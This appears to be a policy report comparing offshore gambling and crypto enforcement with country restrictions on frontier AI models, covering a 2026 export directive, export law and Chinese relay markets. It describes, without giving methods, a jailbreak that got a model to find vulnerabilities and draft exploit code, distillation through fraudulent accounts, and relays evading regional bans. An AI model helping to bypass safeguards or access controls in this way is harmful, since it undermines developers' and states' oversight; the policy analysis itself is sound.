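# What offshore platform enforcement teaches about restricting access to frontier AI models

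## What is being restricted, by whom, and through which levers?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models and offer them over the internet, so by default a customer abroad can use one as easily as a customer at home. To prevent this, some governments and some of the companies use jurisdiction-bound controls, which are rules that allow or forbid access according to a user's country, nationality or corporate ownership. For example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refuses to serve any company controlled by owners in China or another unsupported country, wherever that company operates. Under this rule, announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a stake above 50% counts as control.

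States have faced a similar difficulty for about two decades in trying to control offshore platforms. These are online services offered to a country's residents from abroad without a licence from that country. Regulators have blocked, delisted and prosecuted betting sites and crypto exchanges, with uneven results. How far those results apply to AI depends on how a model reaches its user, which intermediaries are involved, and whether the supplier wants to serve barred customers.

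### Three ways to deliver a model

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to an AI system, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven. Three forms of delivery matter most to the question of who gets access.

With a hosted app, the model runs on computers that the supplier controls, and the user types into the supplier's website or phone app. The supplier holds the user's account and usually the payment details, sees the IP address behind each request, and can refuse further requests.

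An API is the channel through which software sends requests to a hosted model and receives answers. Because the model stays on the supplier's side, the supplier keeps most of its powers, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists as updating safety filters, revoking access, monitoring patterns of use and shutting the system down. But the supplier may not know who the end user is, because an API customer often builds a product and serves customers of its own. That is ordinary business, but it also leaves room for the relay service, a reseller that forwards requests from barred users through its own accounts. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) describes how the user's software sends the relay a message and the name of a model. The relay decrypts the message, picks an upstream service, forwards the request and passes back an answer. The user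 pays the relay. Any know-your-customer (KYC) check, which establishes a customer's identity before or during service, therefore falls on whoever opened the relay's account.

Open weights are model parameters published for download, which anyone with enough hardware can run. The supplier largely loses control of them once they are downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference from hosted models with two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

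Some control remains after the weights are published, though other firms hold most of it. Hugging Face or the code-hosting site GitHub can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users but a weak one to motivated actors, who can find a copy elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) assigns KYC and monitoring after release to distribution platforms and the firms that deploy the model. A developer can also delay publishing the weights. The same framework cites GLM-5.3, whose developer first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights last. Until that final step, the developer could still apply country restrictions to users' accounts.

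### Following one transaction

Offshore platforms include crypto providers, betting sites and streaming sites. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, broadly defines an offshore crypto provider as one created under one jurisdiction's laws that serves clients residing in another. Comsure's *Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (2026) repeats this definition, which includes licensed firms. The enforcement problem arises when a provider lacks a licence, as the exchange Binance did when it served American customers. In betting, the typical offshore platform is a foreign casino site that takes stakes from people in Great Britain without a British licence. A streaming site that shows football in a country where it holds no broadcasting rights is slightly different, since the licence it lacks comes from a private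 rights holder.

A person in Manchester who bets at such a casino finds it through a search engine, an advertisement or an app store. Her internet provider looks up the site's domain name, which the operator bought from a registrar, and carries her traffic to the company that hosts the site. The operator can see her apparent location from her internet address and may ask for identity documents. When she deposits money, the payment goes through her bank, a card network, perhaps a phone wallet, and finally the operator's bank. A separate company may have written the games.

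Each of these parties is a lever, meaning an intermediary or person that a state can act on to enforce a restriction. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* explains how the British regulator uses many of these levers. The Commission first gives the operator 48 hours, down from 14 days, to keep British consumers out by geoblocking (refusing service based on a user's apparent location) or another method. It then writes to the site's registrar and host, and asks Google and Bing to remove the site's pages from British search results. Officials may also place test bets, which yield banking details that the Commission can refer to Visa and Mastercard. It is working to extend this practice to PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay.

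The same list serves for frontier models, with some changes in who fills each place.

| Lever | For an offshore betting site | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and advertisers | Results and advertisements for the casino | Results and advertisements for a chatbot or a relay |
| App stores | The casino's app | The supplier's app |
| Internet providers and registrars | Access to the site; its domain name | Access to the supplier or relay; its domain name |
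| Hosts | The site's servers | The cloud that runs the model; platforms that store open weights |
| Payment firms | Deposits and winnings | Subscriptions, API bills, payments to a relay |
| Operators | The casino company and its managers | The model's supplier; the relay |
| Developers | Authors of the gambling software | Authors of published weights or of software built on them |

The last two rows involve different kinds of law. Operator liability falls on the company or people who run a service, while developer liability makes people who write software legally responsible for what others do with it. For open-weight models, most of the table matters only until the download, because a person who already has the file and the hardware needs no payment firm, app store or remote host to run the model.

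A lever is more effective when fewer substitutes exist at that point in the chain. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and Enright, 2011) followed three months of spam through to the shops it advertised and made over 100 purchases. A handful of banks provided the merchant services for 95% of the advertised medicines, replicas and software. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a study of action against counterfeit sellers, explains that such bottlenecks matter because Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have so much of the market that a site they drop may struggle to replace them. But the 2011 finding does not establish that other trades have a similar bottleneck, especially where customers can pay in crypto.

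### Inbound and outbound restriction

In an inbound restriction, a state keeps its own residents from using a foreign service. Most enforcement against offshore betting and crypto is of this type. The operator and the customer both want to do business, so the state has to put pressure on the operator from a distance or on the intermediaries between them.

In an outbound restriction, a supplier or its home state keeps foreigners from using a domestic service. American limits on Chinese use of American models are outbound, whether they come from the company or from the government, as with the June 2026 directive that interrupted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The supplier is usually willing to restrict access. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's ownership rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China,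 although Anthropic's terms already included a regional ban. According to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), OpenAI also warns that using or reselling its API from an unsupported country may lead to suspension. But suppliers are only willing to go so far, because they lose revenue when they refuse customers, and extra checks annoy the customers they want to keep.

This difference weakens several inferences from betting and crypto. The Gambling Commission has to recheck disrupted sites because their operators have every reason to bring them back. A laboratory that has chosen to refuse Chinese customers will not open mirror sites for them, so the poor record of website blocking is weak evidence about a region ban that the laboratory runs itself. Successful prosecutions are also a poor guide. Where prosecution worked against an exchange, it changed the conduct of an operator that had wanted the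 business. A supplier that already refuses the business has less conduct to change, and liability could at most make it search harder for customers who evade the ban.

Geography also weakens the comparison. British officials can take their evidence to card networks and search engines that do business in Britain, but American officials have no similar leverage over a Chinese internet provider or payment app. Beijing also has little apparent reason to enforce an American export rule for them.

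When a supplier wants to exclude certain users and holds all the account data, its failure to exclude them is better evidence about the limits of the checks themselves than an unlicensed casino's failure would be. If the casino lets British users through its geoblocking, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the cause is a bad filter or a lack of effort.

The betting record also applies fairly directly to relay services, whose operators want barred customers just as offshore casinos do. *Real Money, Fake Models* attributes the growth of this market to regional restrictions and the high price of official access. An outbound restriction can thus create a downstream supplier that is unwilling to enforce it. To act against that supplier, a state must again rely on payments, hosts and domain names, many of them now abroad.

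Some restrictions on AI are inbound. A government that bans its residents from using a foreign chatbot is in much the same position as the Gambling Commission, and the evidence from offshore platform enforcement needs the least adjustment in that case.

### Four aims for a lever

Whether a lever has worked depends on its aim. Four aims are easy to confuse: reducing mass use, denying access to a determined actor, delaying a rival, and gaining visibility or bargaining power.

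British gambling policy aims to prevent illegal gambling at scale. In *KPMG Gibraltar eSummit 2026*, a speech by the Gambling Commission's director of operations, Young (2026) concedes that nobody can fully stamp it out. In the financial year 2025–26, the Commission and its partners disrupted 1,134 websites, meaning that the sites came down or geoblocked British users. That figure measures enforcement activity, and a better test is how many people still gamble illegally. Young reports no consistent or sustained growth in that number over 21 months of data, while acknowledging the margins of error. This stability is a modest result, and it does not show what would have happened without enforcement.

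Denial is a much harder standard to meet. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through distillation despite the company's regional ban. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic, the three conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures cover only the campaigns Anthropic detected, so the total may be larger.

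Suppose a ban stops 95% of the people it covers. If harm rises roughly with the number of users, as it plausibly does in gambling, the ban has removed most of the harm. If the purpose was to keep out one capable laboratory, the same ban may be a complete failure. The people who get through will tend to have the most money, skill and patience, and the laboratory has all three. It can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 attempts and 95% at 59. Real attempts are not independent, since a supplier learns from the ones it catches. Still, Anthropic describes relay networks that replace each banned account with a new one, including a single network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If the laboratory has already collected enough answers to train on, closing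 its accounts does not remove those answers from its possession.

A ban that doesn't prevent access to a restricted model may still delay it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long an actor waits to obtain an adequate substitute. Each route to a substitute (theft, distillation, access through intermediaries, a competitor's release) has a rate per year, and the expected wait in years is 1 divided by the sum of these rates. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a total rate of 0.95, or a wait of about 1.05 years. Suppose intermediaries account for 0.25 of the 0.95 and a government closes them all. The rate falls to 0.70 and the wait rises to about 1.43 years, a gain of about four and a half months. These values are illustrative, not estimates for any real laboratory, but they show how the remaining routes limit the delay gained by closing one. Open-weight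 models are one of those routes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best of them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

Restriction also has to delay adversaries more than defenders. Commey gives defenders, the many people who would use the model to protect systems, a baseline rate of 0.70, slower than the adversaries'. Whenever defenders are slower, restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders get. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because release also arms opportunists who would never have found a substitute themselves.

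The remaining aim is to gain visibility or bargaining power, and a lever can serve this aim even if it fails to deny access. Because the distillation campaigns ran through Anthropic's own service, the company could trace some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. A state can bargain with access only if it can also withhold it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an American framework of January 2025, since rescinded, that placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and gave eighteen close allies preferential access. Publishing the weights gives up both visibility and bargaining power, because the supplier can then neither observe traffic nor withdraw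 access.

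## Which restrictions on frontier models exist, and what law supports them?

Anthropic's terms of service, not American export law, prevent a customer in Shanghai from using Claude. For eighteen days in June 2026, the American government used export law to keep foreigners from using two Claude models, and it has also influenced releases by asking. Company terms, legal orders and official requests can all keep the same person out, but they differ in who has to obey, what happens to those who don't, and who can end the restriction.

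### What the companies forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of the countries where customers may use their APIs, and none of the lists includes mainland China. But these lists restrict customers only by location, so a Chinese company can meet this requirement by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic adopted its ownership rule in September 2025 because companies from restricted regions were using such subsidiaries to access Claude.

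The rule counts indirect holdings towards its 50% threshold, and its wording could also cover other forms of control. If a Beijing company owns a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of a start-up in Berlin, the start-up may not use Claude, even though Germany is a supported country. The rule does allow a Chinese citizen employed by a German-owned firm in Berlin to use it.

Anthropic argued that the law in such countries can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer. It also feared that these companies would use Claude for military applications or to train competing models through distillation.

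A customer who evades these rules breaches a contract, and the supplier's usual remedy is to close the account. Some gaps in the country lists also have a legal cause. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. A supplier can drop its own rule at any time, but it needs a licence or a change in the law to provide a service that sanctions forbid.

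Regulators in some other countries have had DeepSeek's chatbot removed from app stores, and China proposed export controls on AI technologies in October 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that block much cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security.

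Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case into writing code that showed how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, Anthropic refused a request from officials to fix the weakness or withdraw the model (related in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

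On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, although lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the export rules.

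The order took effect immediately, and within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address gives at most a user's location, so it can't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from her American colleague at the next desk.

Threatening a domestic operator with penalties worked very quickly. No gambling regulator has comparable power over a casino abroad. But the order also cut off Americans, whom the government had not meant to exclude. Because nobody could use the models, the episode does not show how well a nationality restriction would stop foreigners who tried to get around it.

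Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the technique as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. If these results are correct, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 denied them little that they could not get elsewhere, at least by this technique.

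That reply assumes a particular standard for control. Hoefer (2026) contrasts two standards in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an incremental-risk standard, a government restricts a model only if it materially expands what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based standard, a government can restrict a model for having a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer takes the capability-based standard seriously because nobody can recall a capability that has spread. This worry applies more to open weights than to a hosted model. The capability-based standard is also much easier to administer, since officials don't have to survey everything adversaries already have.

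The government may have had another motive. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Hoefer notes that the early reports of a China link rested on one source, and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. A nationality rule is an odd way to fix a hole in the safeguards, because the hole is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. Restricting who may hold an account makes more sense if the fear was that a Chinese group would distil the model.

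On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, exempting a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor put the list at more than 100 American institutions, whereas about 200 firms had access through Glasswing earlier in the month, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which cites a copy of the letter.

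Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Anthropic also announced four commitments:

- to give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
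- to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks (techniques that bypass a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse;
- to dedicate staff and computing power to joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, partly a continuation of earlier work, rather than as terms of a licence. But Lutnick cited a commitment to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases" when he granted the partial clearance, so it evidently helped. Informal control continued after the formal controls were gone, since Anthropic wrote on the day they ended that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to its international partners.

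### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers would voluntarily let the government examine certain frontier models before release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the review period at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models.

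OpenAI was the next company to release a frontier model, launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Anthropic's partial clearance. It gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch and said publicly that it changed the plan at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

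As far as is known, Commerce had sent OpenAI no order, and OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the result as de facto licensing, because the directive against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to everyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, so the timing does not prove coercion. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, and had good reason to think it could not safely refuse the request.

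Whether a restriction is labeled a request or a requirement matters legally. Just Security argued that the administration could not have imposed mandatory licensing without invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or obtaining a new one from Congress. A request needs no such authority, and if the company agrees to it, a court has very little to review.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for information about it in September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect allies directly.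 The UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards alongside the American government before the model's launch, and an exclusive American preview might end that arrangement.

By December 2026, then, the main American restrictions rested on quite different foundations.

| Restriction | Basis | Who has to comply | Consequence of breach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported-country lists | Company terms | Customers and resellers | Suspended or closed account | In force |
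| Anthropic's ownership rule | Company terms | Corporate customers | Closed account | In force |
| Sanctions covering cloud services | Law | American suppliers | Legal penalties | In force for certain services to Russia |
| Directive of 12 June | Export law, disputed | Anthropic | Civil and criminal penalties | Lifted 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 limited preview | Government request | OpenAI, by agreement | None stated | Broad launch approved 8 July |
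| Pre-release review | Executive order | Developers that take part | None stated | Terms unpublished |

The restrictions in the first two rows are not export controls, although they exclude many of the same people and the companies justify them partly by national security. For example, a relay service that resells Claude in China clearly breaks Anthropic's terms. Whether it also breaks American export law depends on whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

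### Is remote use an export?

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An export in the ordinary sense means sending or taking any of these out of the United States.

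A deemed export happens inside the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to an employee from India, the regulations treat this as an export to India, even if the employee never leaves California. The company may therefore need a licence to share designs with that employee.

BIS normally sets licence requirements by publishing rules, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Lutnick sent Anthropic the same kind of letter, but it covered every foreign national in the world.

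According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits well. On 18 June four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute prescribes for identifying emerging technologies. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. The military-intelligence provision might justify refusing a Chinese intelligence officer, but it is much harder to see how it justifies refusing a Canadian paralegal.

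Even if the provisions apply, Commerce has to identify something that Anthropic exports. Rozenshtein considers whether that could be the model's weights, its outputs, or access to the running model. The weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they stay on the supplier's servers when a customer uses an API. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them, including some of the researchers who might fix the safeguards.

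Outputs do reach the customer, so if Fable 5 gives a user abroad information necessary to develop a controlled cyberweapon, that answer may itself be technology, and sending it may be an export. This seems to be the government's strongest argument, but it covers only certain answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay also observes that Lutnick's letter named the models and not any category of output.

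The broadest argument is that access itself releases the technology. Commerce could point to distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, and to Anthropic's complaints about Chinese laboratories. But those complaints concern millions of coordinated exchanges, so they give little support for treating one question from one foreign user as a transfer of the model.

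Past practice at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly supports the view that remote use of a hosted model is not an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website.

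The Harvard Law Review essay also compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from object code, much as a laboratory can partly reconstruct a model from its answers through distillation. Yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of slow and imperfect reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make ordinary model use one.

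Anthropic might also have invoked the exception for published software. The regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated, and Fable 5 had been open to the general public. Commerce could reply that Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but kept the software to itself. That reply would be awkward, because the deemed-export theory fails unless serving a model releases it, and if serving does release it, offering Fable 5 to the public begins to look like publication. The exception fits open weights much better, since anyone can download the file.

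Rozenshtein calls the legal framework facially plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay calls the government's theory a considerable stretch. Their views are closer than these descriptions suggest, because Rozenshtein is confident mainly about controls on weights and dangerous outputs, and he also doubts that remote use is in itself an export. Under the published rules, the case against a blanket ban on foreign use looks stronger than the case for it. An order limited to specified outputs or to users linked to listed countries would be easier to defend.

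### A lawsuit without a ruling, and a bill without a Senate vote

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, and asked the judge to vacate the directive. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had signalled it would seek an injunction.

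Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials". Congress exempted such materials from the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to protect the free exchange of ideas. The argument would have mattered most if the government had invoked sanctions law as an alternative basis for the order.

Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to a notice from its own lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore did not decide whether remote use is an export. Commerce withdrew the order without conceding that it lacked the power to issue another, and a short restriction may well end before any court can rule on it.

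Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that Commerce may control. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the directive. The Lobby's page on the bill lists it as with the Senate Banking Committee and still awaiting a Senate vote. BillTrack50's summary defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from outside the item's physical location, where this poses a serious national security risk.

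Opponents of the directive cite the bill as evidence that Commerce does not already have the power, since Congress would have little reason to grant it again. The inference has some force but is not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt. Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that existing law does not "explicitly address" remote access.

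The Act also would not by itself bar anyone from using Claude. Commerce would still have to establish that a model is an item under its jurisdiction and then impose a control on it. The clearest attempt to do so was the January 2025 framework for model weights, but in May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the framework.

Kurland (2026) explains in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* that in November 2026 Commerce restricted one kind of remote access, China's use of advanced computing power located elsewhere. That rule concerns the computing power a Chinese company needs to train or run its own models. It does not cover a customer in China who sends prompts to a model that an American company runs, so the supplier's terms are still the main barrier for that customer.

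## How well have country bans on AI models worked?

Country bans have not kept American models out of China. It is harder to say how much they have reduced use there, because nobody has observed what use would be without them. The early evidence comes from academic studies of ChatGPT, but much of the later evidence comes from the companies whose bans failed and from governments in dispute with each other.

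### The first measurements, 2022 to 2024

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it excluded several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. The Chinese government added its own restrictions. If these barriers worked, people in the excluded countries should have used ChatGPT very little. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in preprints, the papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them.

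Their method relies on early versions of ChatGPT having overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They then ran the classifier on about 234,000 biomedical preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv, and about 106,000 from arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. They used OpenAI's list of supported countries to determine which authors had legal access.

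The classifier flagged some abstracts posted before ChatGPT's launch, nearly all of which must be false positives. Among biomedical preprints, it flagged 2.35% of these older abstracts from barred countries and 2.01% from open ones. On arXiv, the rates were 2.77% for barred countries and 4.45% for open ones. The higher false positive rate for open countries on arXiv makes their use look higher than it was, which works against the study's main finding.

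Other chatbots may also leave similar traces. To deal with this, the study separates out a "clean period" from ChatGPT's launch to 5 February 2023, when it was the only major chatbot open to the public. The "full period" continues to March 2024, by which time Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had released competitors. For each period, the researchers estimated a regression of the form

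use = β₀ + β₁ × (no author has legal access) + subject + month + error,

where use is 1 if the classifier flags the abstract and 0 otherwise. β₁ is then the gap between barred and open countries, after allowing for subject and month. A positive value means more use where OpenAI forbids it. The margins of error below are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Preprints compared | Gap in clean period (percentage points) | Gap in full period (percentage points) |
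|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 0.0 ± 1.8 | +7.9 ± 1.4 |
| arXiv | −2.1 ± 2.5 | +2.2 ± 1.6 |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 ± 2.2 | +2.2 ± 1.6 |

The most secure finding is the level of use in China. By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of Chinese preprints, compared with 11% of those from countries with legal access. False positives of 2% to 4% are too few to explain the Chinese figure. Chinese chatbots cannot explain much of it either, because Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major one, was open only to invited users until the end of that month. Many Chinese scientists were evidently using a service that OpenAI had tried to block them from using.

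The absence of a gap during the clean period is weak evidence that the ban failed. The period lasted about ten weeks, and scientists had posted very few papers written with ChatGPT by then. In biomedical fields outside computational work, the regression's baseline for open countries was 2.6%, barely above the false-positive rate. Even a ban that stopped all use would have moved the estimate by about a percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

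The full period has a different weakness, because demand for ChatGPT may differ between countries. Scientists who write in a second language have more to gain from a tool that polishes English. Suppose that 30% of Chinese abstracts would have shown signs of ChatGPT if OpenAI had allowed it. The observed 22% would then mean that the ban had cut use by about a quarter, even though use was still twice as high as in open countries. To address this, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea, and again found more use in the barred countries. This comparison is fairer, but it assumes that Chinese and Korean scientists wanted ChatGPT equally. Researchers can't check that assumption against a period before the ban, because the ban began when ChatGPT launched.

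Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that polishing abstracts is only one use of ChatGPT, and that scientists may be better than other workers at getting round restrictions. More than 80% of the preprints from barred countries came from China, so the study provides little evidence about Russia or Iran. The evidence supports the claim that the restriction did not prevent widespread use by scientists in China, but nobody knows how much it reduced that use. This is a narrower claim than Bao and colleagues' conclusion that the restriction "has proven ineffective in science".

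Italy allows a before-and-after comparison that China does not. Italians could use ChatGPT until 31 March 2023, lost access after their data protection authority intervened, and regained it on 28 April. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that during the ban, Italian programmers' output fell at first and then recovered. The drop suggests that the ban briefly disrupted work. Programmers may have recovered by getting round the block, but they could also have switched to another tool or gone back to working without one, and output data can't distinguish between these explanations. The ban was also too short to show much about a permanent restriction, which would give a market in ways around it time to develop.

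### The relay market

That market was already forming in 2023. People in barred countries could buy ready-made accounts and foreign phone numbers, and entrepreneurs ran proxy servers for them. OpenAI tightened its blocking in July 2024 after it kept detecting API traffic from China. By 2026 the trade was known as "transfer stations" and had its own supply chain. Qian describes that supply chain in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, based on public discussions and informal conversations with participants.

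The chain has three layers. At the top, merchants supply accounts in bulk, along with the phone numbers and foreign payment cards needed to open them. In the middle, the relay pools these accounts. The customers at the bottom are individual developers, companies that use Claude internally, app builders, professors, students, hobbyists, and smaller resellers who resell access on the shopping site Taobao.

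Few participants run more than one or two links of this chain. Anthropic can close every account that a relay holds, but the merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers still want access. According to Qian, a replacement relay can be running within hours. An offshore casino, by contrast, has a brand, a licence somewhere and player balances to protect.

The trade is also fairly open. In Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, six of about 30 tenants in one office building sell access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. One person's account of one building can't establish the size of the market, and a count of relays, such as the security firm Team Cymru's, doesn't measure how many customers each one has. Relays generally also break Chinese law, which requires AI services to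 register and pass a security assessment. Qian reports that small ones usually escape punishment, although Chinese police have acted against some relays.

### Why banned access can be cheap

Research on digital piracy, which Bao and colleagues cite, suggests how a leaky ban can still be useful. It raises the cost of use, and this discourages casual users even if professionals carry on. On this theory, Claude should cost more in China than elsewhere. Yet Chinese developers told Qian of paying as little as 10% of the official price. A common rate is one yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar, or about 14% of the official price at seven yuan to the dollar. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which suppliers bill for API use.)

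Much of the discount comes from Anthropic's pricing. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee while API customers pay per token, and a heavy subscriber can use far more than the fee would buy through the API. Suppose a $200 subscription allows $2,000 worth of use at API prices. A relay that divides the subscription among several customers can charge them 10% of the API price and still recover its $200. Some other sources of access are even cheaper, such as free credit for new accounts, other people's unused allowances, and discounts meant for universities or companies. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost the relay almost nothing, though Qian could not establish how common they are.

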